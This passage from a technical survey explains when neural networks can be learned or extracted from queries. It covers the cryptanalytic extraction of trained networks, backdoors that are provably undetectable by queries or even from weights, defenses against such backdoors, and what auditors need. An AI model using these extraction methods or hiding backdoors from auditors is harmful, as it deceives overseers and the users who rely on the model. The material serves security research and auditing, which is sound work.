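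Bumps like this arise from groups of nearly identical neurons whose effects almost cancel. Chen, Klivans and Meka prove that a much smaller network can approximate such a group. Their algorithm measures rates of change at evenly spaced points along a line, treats the differences between them as candidate neurons, and combines the candidates with linear regression.

### Attention layers

Language models also use attention layers, which are smooth, so they have no bends to find. An attention layer reads a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers. In the simplest case it has one *head*, described by a matrix W and a vector v. If q is the last token, each token x gets a weight proportional to exp(x · Wq), and the output is the weighted average of the values x · v. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that on the order of d² queries are enough to recover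 W and v exactly.

Sequences of one or two tokens are enough. A sequence containing only q returns q · v, so d such queries reveal v. If the learner then places the token q + u in front of q, the output changes by

(u · v) · r / (1 + r), where r = exp(u · Wq).

The learner already knows u · v, so it can solve for r. For example, if u · v = 2 and the output rises by 1.5, then r = 3 and u · Wq = ln 3, which is one linear equation in the entries of W. Suitable choices of u and q give the d² equations needed to solve for W.

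With H heads, the learner sees only the sum of their outputs. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, separate them by repeating the token q. With m copies of q after q + u, the output differs from the output for q alone by

Σₕ (u · vₕ) · rₕ / (m + rₕ).

As m grows, the contribution of a head with a small rₕ fades sooner than that of a head with a large rₕ. The values for m = 1 to 2H determine every rₕ and u · vₕ, and further queries show which of these numbers belong to the same head. This takes exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries in total. For eight heads and d = 64, that is 131,057 queries of at most 17 tokens each.

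Kim and Kim recover a matrix Wₕ and a vector vₕ for each head, but not the smaller matrices that a real model multiplies to get them. Heads with the same Wₕ merge into one. The theorem also assumes exact outputs. Small rounding errors can become much larger errors in the recovered weights, and no single limit on this growth holds for all targets.

| Target | Main conditions | What the learner recovers | Order of the number of queries |
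|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden ReLU layer | bounded weights and biases | average behaviour on Gaussian inputs | polynomial |
| One hidden ReLU layer | general position | the exact function | d₁ · d + d₁ · log(1/δ) |
| Two hidden ReLU layers | general position, first layer no wider than the input, no ignored neurons | the exact function | polynomial |
| One attention head | exact outputs, v not zero | W and v | d² |
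| H attention heads | exact outputs | Wₕ and vₕ for each distinct head | H · d² |

Kim and Kim extend their result to a Transformer, the standard design for language models, but only with a single layer and under further conditions. Their learner can also submit any vectors as tokens, while users of a language model must choose from a fixed vocabulary. Kim and Kim cite 2024 work that recovered the hidden dimension and one matrix of production language models, a small part of each model.

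### Networks that contain a pseudorandom function

Some deeper networks can't be recovered efficiently if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved this by building networks that compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can predict even after querying them.

Pseudorandom functions take bits as inputs, but a learner can also query a network between the bit strings, for example at 0.5. The bends there could reveal the weights, and with them the secret key. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prevent this with a construction by Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi. It rounds each coordinate to 1 if it is positive and to 0 otherwise, so the input (0.8, −1.3, 0.4) becomes 101. A ReLU network is continuous and can't jump from 0 to 1, so the rounding produces fractions in a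 narrow band near zero. The network therefore subtracts a penalty B(z), which is large enough to make the output 0 whenever a coordinate of z lies in this band:

ReLU( f(round(z)) − B(z) )

Here f is the pseudorandom function. The penalty does not depend on the key, so the key affects each answer only through the value of f at one bit string. Anyone who can query f on bit strings can therefore compute the network's answer to any real-valued query. An efficient learner for the network would also predict f.

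The band can be narrow without enormous weights. With 128 Gaussian coordinates and a band 0.001 wide, only about 5% of inputs have a coordinate inside the band. No efficient learner can get the average squared error on Gaussian inputs down to 1/16, while a copy that always outputs ½ has an error of at most ¼.

Rounding and the penalty add two hidden layers to those needed for f. Under decisional Diffie–Hellman, a stronger version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, four layers are enough to compute a pseudorandom function, so networks with six hidden layers are hard to learn. If Learning with Errors, the lattice problem of solving linear equations with small errors, is hard, then networks with some constant number of hidden layers are also hard to learn. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues do not specify that number.

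Efficient learners with queries therefore exist for all networks with one hidden layer, but not for all networks with six. The cases in between remain open in general. Settling them seems closely related to the question of how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prove that learning from random Gaussian examples alone is already hard for networks with two hidden layers, under a related lattice assumption called Learning with Rounding.

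### Trained networks with visible scores

The hardness theorem concerns networks built around a secret key, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce one. Since 2020, cryptographers have treated a trained network much like a block cipher, an encryption method that also alternates linear and nonlinear steps. The important difference is that a ReLU network responds linearly to small changes in its input, while a good cipher scrambles even the smallest change.

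A classifier usually computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Since 2020, researchers have had methods for recovering networks with any number of layers when these scores are visible, and since 2024 they have had a polynomial-time method. In 2026, Liu and colleagues used this approach to extract trained deep networks from start to finish.

These methods assumed that the attacker knows the number and width of the layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed this assumption for fully connected ReLU networks, where each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, by recovering the layer sizes together with the weights. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did the same for convolutional networks,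 which apply the same small filter across an image. Its attack recovered the architecture of every network tested with few additional queries, whether the attacker saw the scores or only the predicted class, so keeping the architecture secret is weak protection.

### When only the predicted class is visible

Many services return only a label such as "dog" or "car". This hides the bends in the scores, but the boundary between two classes also bends where a neuron switches. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, claimed that these bends are enough to recover all the weights with polynomially many queries and in polynomial time. Their largest example was a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs with four hidden layers, 832 neurons and 935,370 parameters. The best previous method would have taken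 about 2²⁵⁶ steps.

The claim assumes a fully connected ReLU network with a known architecture, very precise arithmetic, and permission to submit any real-valued input. Every neuron must also affect the boundary between classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, part of the procedure read the network's internal values instead of estimating them from labels. Carlini and colleagues later added a demonstration that used only labels, but its target was an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Its specially chosen weights and biases made recovery much easier.

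In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (October 2025), Ito, Miura and Todo challenged the claim that the method is polynomial. The method needs inputs on both sides of each neuron's switching point, but in deep networks some neurons almost never switch. They trained networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). The smallest switching probabilities fell exponentially with depth. If a neuron is inactive on only one input in a billion, two random inputs fall on different sides of its switching point about once in 500 million pairs.

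A neuron that is always inactive contributes nothing, so a copy can leave it out. A neuron that is always active passes its weighted sum on to every later layer, so missing one introduces errors into everything recovered after it. The number of queries needed to find an input that switches a neuron off can therefore grow exponentially with depth, and if the neuron never switches off, no such input exists.

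Ito and colleagues also proposed a partial remedy. An always-active neuron is effectively linear, so its effect can be recovered from the next layer, combined with that layer's weights. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(w · x + 100) and w · x almost never falls below −100, the copy can use w · x + 100 instead. The copy then matches the target except on inputs that switch the neuron off.

Two papers from August and September 2026 made extraction from labels more practical. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reduced the computing time by several orders of magnitude, including for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, then extracted trained deep networks using nothing but labels. They found a way to determine on which side each neuron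 is active without additional queries. Their targets had 784 inputs and 16 neurons per hidden layer:

| | Four hidden layers | Six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13,546 | 14,090 |
| Queries | about 5.3 billion | about 106 billion |
| Queries per parameter | about 390,000 | about 7.5 million |
| Agreement with the MNIST network | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Agreement with the Fashion-MNIST network | 100.0% | 99.7% |

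The extraction recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of Gaussian inputs. At 1,000 queries per second, extracting the smaller networks would take about two months, and extracting the larger ones would take more than three years.

These experiments show that labels alone can be enough to recover small trained networks, but they do not settle the objection from 2025. None of the four networks had an always-active neuron, so the experiments did not test the remedy for such neurons. The networks had at most six hidden layers, and the resources needed rose twentyfold when two layers were added.

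Chen, Klivans and Meka suggest that a provider might make extraction provably hard by adding the right kind of noise to the answers, and that lower bounds on the number of queries needed could help the provider decide how many to allow each user.

### A copy can miss the target's adversarial examples

An exact copy of a network has the same adversarial examples as the original, because they give the same answer on every input. A copy that is accurate on typical inputs may have different ones, because adversarial examples can be inputs that random sampling almost never produces.

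A narrow bump can produce such a region. Suppose a classifier takes one real input and computes a score of 1, except in an interval of width one millionth starting at 0.3, where the score dips to −1 and returns to 1. The classifier outputs label 1 when the score is positive and 0 otherwise. A copy whose score is always 1 gives a different label on only about one Gaussian input in five million, and its average squared error is about one in two million. But an attacker who can move inputs by 0.1 can change the original classifier's label on about 7.6% of inputs, since those are close enough to the dip. The copy's label never changes, so testing the copy would reveal none of these attacks.

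When each input has many values, even a wide region where a copy and its target disagree can be easy to miss in an accuracy figure and easy for an attacker to reach. The copy of the four-layer MNIST network disagrees with its target on about 1.5% of Gaussian inputs. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a standard theorem of geometry, implies that at least half of all Gaussian inputs then lie within distance 2.2 of a point where the two disagree, whatever the shape of the region. A typical input has length 28, so reaching such a point changes it by at most about 8%. The two networks give different labels there, so at most one of them still gives the original label. The agreement figures come from random noise, so they don't show how often the copies agree with their targets on images of digits or clothes.

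Copies that treat rarely switching neurons as linear have a similar weakness. An attacker may be able to find an input that makes such a neuron switch, even if random inputs almost never do, and the copy is unreliable on that input.

An inexact copy can still help an attacker, who can search the copy for adversarial examples and test each one on the target with a single query. But the target may have adversarial examples even if a search of the copy finds none.

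## What can a model's code reveal that its answers cannot?

Someone who recovers an exact copy of a network from its answers doesn't need the original code, because the copy is also code for the same function. But queries cannot recover every function, and when they can't, even deliberately scrambled code can reveal more than any feasible number of answers. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved this with a pair of programs in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010).

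### A secret that any code gives away

The first program, C, contains two secret k-bit strings, α and β. It outputs β when its input is α and k zeros on every other input. The second program, D, takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Suppose k = 3, α = 101 and β = 110. C then outputs 110 on the input 101 and 000 on the other seven inputs. D outputs 1 when given C's code, and 0 when given the code of a program Z that always outputs 000. Anyone who has D's code and the code of a program that is either C or Z can therefore tell which it is by running D on it once. Scrambling the code makes no difference, because D only runs it.

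Someone who can only query the two programs has no code for C to give to D. They must either find α, which is the singleton search problem again, or write their own program that happens to output β on α. If the secrets are random, each attempt succeeds with probability about 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 128, the chance that any of a trillion queries succeeds is about 3 in 10²⁷.

C and D can be combined into one program, with an extra input bit that selects which one to run. Anyone who has the code can separate C from D and run one on the other. An ideal obfuscator would rewrite any program so that the new code computes the same function but is no more useful than query access. Barak and colleagues conclude that no such general obfuscator exists.

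Boolean circuits need a more complicated construction, because they take inputs of a fixed length and a scrambled circuit may be too long to serve as its own input. If one-way functions exist, D can instead work with encrypted bits. It performs three tasks:

- It gives out encryptions of the bits of α.
- Given two encrypted bits and an operation such as AND, it returns an encryption of the result.
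- Given encryptions of the bits of β, it returns α.

Someone with code for C can go through its gates in order and have D compute each one on encrypted bits. This produces encryptions of β's bits, and D returns α when given them. With k = 128 and 10,000 gates, the process takes 128 + 10,000 + 1 = 10,129 calls to D. Someone who can only make queries can make the same kinds of call but doesn't know C's gates.

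Barak and colleagues add a third part that outputs the rest of the source code when its input is α. Anyone who has any circuit for the combined function can then reconstruct all of the original source code. Some of the bits in that source code look random to an efficient querier.

The example is artificial and does not show that the code of ordinary networks contains such secrets. Code also gives no advantage over queries for any class that a learner can identify exactly and efficiently with queries, since the learner's output is then as useful as the code.

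### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company could add a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application. Tests on random applications would not find it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether better-chosen queries could find it.

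Let h be a classifier from honest training and h̃ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if, for every polynomial-time test T that can query the classifier, the difference

| Pr [ T(h) = 1 ] − Pr [ T(h̃) = 1 ] |

is smaller than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, once the security parameter n is large enough. In practice n corresponds to the length of the secret key. The definition has the same form as that of a pseudorandom function, with h in place of the random function.

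Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, every training algorithm has a black-box undetectable backdoor. In outline, the backdoored classifier h̃ gives the same answers as the original classifier h except on inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. A querier would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help, because a signature on one message does not reveal how to sign another.

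Queries therefore cannot certify robustness in general. Suppose honest training always produces a perfectly robust classifier h. The backdoored classifier h̃ then has an adversarial example near every input. Now suppose an efficient certifier uses only queries, approves robust classifiers with probability at least 2/3, and approves classifiers like h̃ with probability at most 1/3. It would distinguish h from h̃ with an advantage of at least 1/3, which the theorem rules out. The argument applies to any training algorithm, but only when the perturbation budget is large enough to insert a signature.

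An auditor who reads the code of h̃ might notice that it contains a signature check. But even with the complete code, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which h and h̃ differ.

### Repairing a model without finding the backdoor

A user may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. A change much smaller than the noise has little effect on the average. If the true labels vary smoothly, the averaged model remains accurate. The user has to know roughly how much an attacker can change an input, because a larger change than expected can still get past the defence.

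*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness of smoothing. An attacker who targets one input can corrupt the model's answers throughout the region around it while barely changing the model's overall accuracy. The paper's methods instead query the model at random points from the whole input distribution, where an accurate model is usually right.

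The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so the most common answer over many repetitions is almost certainly right, even if the program is always wrong when it computes x + y directly.

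Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to models whose true outputs are close to a linear function of n input numbers. To predict the output at x*, their method queries the model at two random points on a line through x* and extrapolates linearly from the two answers. Each point, taken separately, is uniformly distributed. Taking the median over many such pairs removes the effect of the few points where the model is badly wrong.

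Small errors in the answers grow in the prediction. If the two points are 0.90 and 0.99 away from x*, and each answer can be off by 0.01, the prediction can be off by 0.21. In high dimensions most random points are at similar distances from x*, so the error can grow by a factor proportional to n. But the method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

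Another method repairs classifiers on bit strings by using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the suspicious model's large Fourier coefficients. Suppose the inputs are uniform and the true labels follow a decision tree of depth 3. Every non-zero coefficient of the tree then has size at least 0.25. If the suspicious model is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, each of its coefficients is within 2√ε of the tree's. This bound is about 0.04 for ε = 1/2,304, the largest error for which the theorem applies to such trees. The learner can therefore tell which of the tree's coefficients are non-zero, whichever errors the attacker chose. It then estimates their values from fresh labelled examples, so the attacker has essentially no influence on the repaired model.

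These guarantees require the suspicious model to be accurate, which the user can check on random examples, but they assume nothing else about it. They also require the inputs to have a known distribution and the true labels to have a simple structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use Feldman's theorem on agnostic learning to show that no such repair method can both work for every distribution and be substantially faster than learning from scratch. No one knows whether tasks like classifying photographs or loan applications have enough structure for this kind of repair.

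### Checking one suspicious input

A defender may also wait until an input arrives and then decide whether it triggers a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a function f from a known class.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger, x*.
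3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, and must decide which.

The defender can read the function's code. The attacker has to choose the original function, f, before learning the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could swap the original and altered functions, and no defender could tell them apart.

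If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 − Θ(dε), where d is the VC dimension, or ½ if that is larger. To achieve this, the defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function it received and uses them to predict the suspicious input's label. At least 80% of samples this small contain no altered inputs, so their labels match f. The defender repeats this with many samples and raises the alarm if most predictions differ from the function's output on that input. For d = 10 and ε = one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the defender wins about 99.98% of the time.

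This defender never looks at the code. Christiano and colleagues also show that the method is efficient for every class with an efficient PAC learner, if ε is small enough.

For decision trees and uniform inputs, reading the code makes defence much faster. The defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input and raises the alarm if the input reaches a very deep leaf. Suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the alarm sounds for leaves deeper than 20. A leaf at depth t receives a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of inputs, so fewer than 0.05% of random inputs set off the alarm. If x* reaches a leaf at depth 20 or less in both f and f*, at most 40 bits determine both paths. The trees disagree on every input that shares those bits, which is at least one in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) inputs. An attacker who may only change the tree's answers on a smaller fraction of inputs must therefore use a deep leaf in at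 least one tree. Since the trigger is random, it rarely reaches a deep leaf in f, so the deep leaf is almost always in f*, and the defender detects it.

A defender without the code could also succeed by using the search for Fourier coefficients to learn the tree from queries. But that takes many queries, while reading the tree takes only as long as using it once.

### Why weights do not settle the question

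Reading a neural network's code is often not enough to verify its properties efficiently. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every such network unless P = NP.

A short construction shows why checking robustness is hard even at a single input. Take a logical formula that is an AND of clauses, each with three different variables, such as "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃". Deciding whether some setting of the variables makes all the clauses true is a standard NP-complete problem. Now build a network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. For the clause above, include the neuron

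ReLU( 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃ ),

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable, also add the term

xᵢ − 2 · ReLU( xᵢ − ½ ),

which is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Let G be the sum of all these terms. If some setting makes every clause true, G is 0 there. If none does, G is at least 1 everywhere, even when the inputs are fractions.

The classifier outputs 1 if G is below ½ and 0 otherwise. When all inputs are ½, G is half the number of variables, so the label is 0. An attacker who can move each input by up to ½ can change this label if and only if the formula has a solution. Anyone who could always check robustness at this point could therefore tell whether any such formula has a solution.

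The network has only one hidden layer, and a querier can often recover such networks exactly. But finding an attack remains hard even with the weights, though a single query confirms an attack once someone finds it.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and weights can provide proofs for particular networks. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ − 2)

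is positive, and an attacker can change each coordinate of the input (1, 1) by up to 0.1. The first neuron's sum then stays between 1.7 and 2.3, and the second's between −4.4 and −3.6, so the second neuron is always off. F therefore stays between 1.7 and 2.3, and the classifier is robust at this input. Without knowing something about the network's structure, a querier could never rule out a narrow dip between the points it had tested. In larger networks, such ranges become wider from layer to layer, and the calculation may fail to prove robustness even when the network is robust.

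### Code that is deliberately hard to read

The ideal obfuscator is impossible, but a weaker kind is enough to hide a backdoor. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* scrambles circuits so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one in 2021 from well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

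Christiano and colleagues use such an obfuscator to show that, if one-way functions also exist, no efficient defender can win their game for polynomial-size circuits. The original function f is a scrambled circuit for a pseudorandom function. The altered function f* uses a *punctured* key, which lets it compute the pseudorandom function everywhere except at x*, and it stores the wrong label for x*.

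A third circuit, which has the same punctured key but stores the correct label, shows why the defender fails. It computes the same function as f, so the obfuscator makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the stored label. To tell which label is correct, the defender would have to predict the pseudorandom function at x* from the punctured key, and no efficient algorithm can do this. The defender therefore has at most a negligible advantage over guessing, even with the complete code and the input that triggers the backdoor.

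An auditor could reject code that looks scrambled, since ordinary training doesn't produce it. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also found backdoors that this check would miss, in networks with one hidden layer whose weights are chosen at random. The dishonest trainer follows the training algorithm exactly and manipulates only the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even given all the weights and training data. This holds for networks with cosine neurons if certain lattice problems are hard, and for ReLU networks if it is hard to find a large, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

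The proof doesn't cover the usual way of training neural networks, in which gradient descent adjusts every layer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors can be made to survive such training, but the signature-based backdoors can survive further gradient descent.

For networks with random hidden weights, the client can prevent the manipulation by supplying the random numbers and requiring a proof that the company used them. Such proofs exist in cryptography, but producing one takes considerably more computation than the training. The client must also specify the training algorithm, and many clients hire a company because they lack the expertise to do so.

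### How much secrecy costs an attacker

Keeping the code secret also makes a model harder to attack. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) ask how many queries an attacker needs to do at least half as well as someone who knows the classifier completely. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the input distribution, the true labels and the training algorithm, but not the training examples. After its queries, the attacker must commit to a plan for how to change each possible input.

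Each query has two possible answers, so q queries can lead to at most 2^q different plans. Suppose any single plan works against at most a fraction s of the classifiers that training could have produced. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker then needs

q ≥ log₂ ( (1 − κ) / s ).

If s is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the attacker needs at least 100 queries to succeed 99% of the time. Classifiers are therefore harder to attack when their boundaries depend strongly on the random training data.

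Głuch and Urbanke apply the bound to nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. In their task, the two classes lie on parallel line segments. The boundary between them depends on the positions of nearby training points, so its shape in one place reveals little about its shape elsewhere. To come close enough to the best possible attack, an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples.

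Głuch and Urbanke also study a task in which the two classes lie on concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. For networks with quadratic neurons, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the dimension. They cite an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which such a network, trained on a million examples in 500 dimensions, had an estimated error of 10⁻²⁰, so an evaluator who tested random inputs would practically never see an error. Yet an attacker who could move inputs by about 0.18 could make the network fail on about half of them.

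These bounds offer limited protection. Many attackers can easily make a few hundred or even a million queries, and the extraction attacks on small trained networks used billions. The bounds also don't show that secrecy protects every model, because if a training algorithm produces nearly the same boundary each time, the attacker has little to find out.

### What auditors need

The same limits matter to outside auditors, who often have only query access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should also have access to a model's weights, internal activations and gradients. This would let them search for failures more effectively, study how the model produces its outputs, and test how it behaves after further training. The paper also recommends giving auditors information about how the developer built and tested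 the model, such as its training data, methods and internal evaluations.

The theory supports much of this argument. Queries measure average behaviour well. If a model passes 10,000 independent random tests, an auditor can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.03% of such inputs. But at a million uses a day, that could still mean 300 failures a day, and the auditor learns even less from these tests about inputs an attacker has chosen.

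Those inputs are easier to find with the model's weights. Many attacks need the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each input value. Measuring these rates from numerical outputs, as in network extraction, takes 150,529 queries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. With the weights, standard software can calculate the whole gradient using about as much computation as a few queries.

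The hardness results also show why weights alone may not be enough for an audit. An auditor who finds no attack has not proved that none exists, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide a backdoor even from someone who reads every weight. Records of the training process can help with such backdoors if the auditor can verify them. For the networks with random hidden weights, the records would have to include the source of the random numbers.
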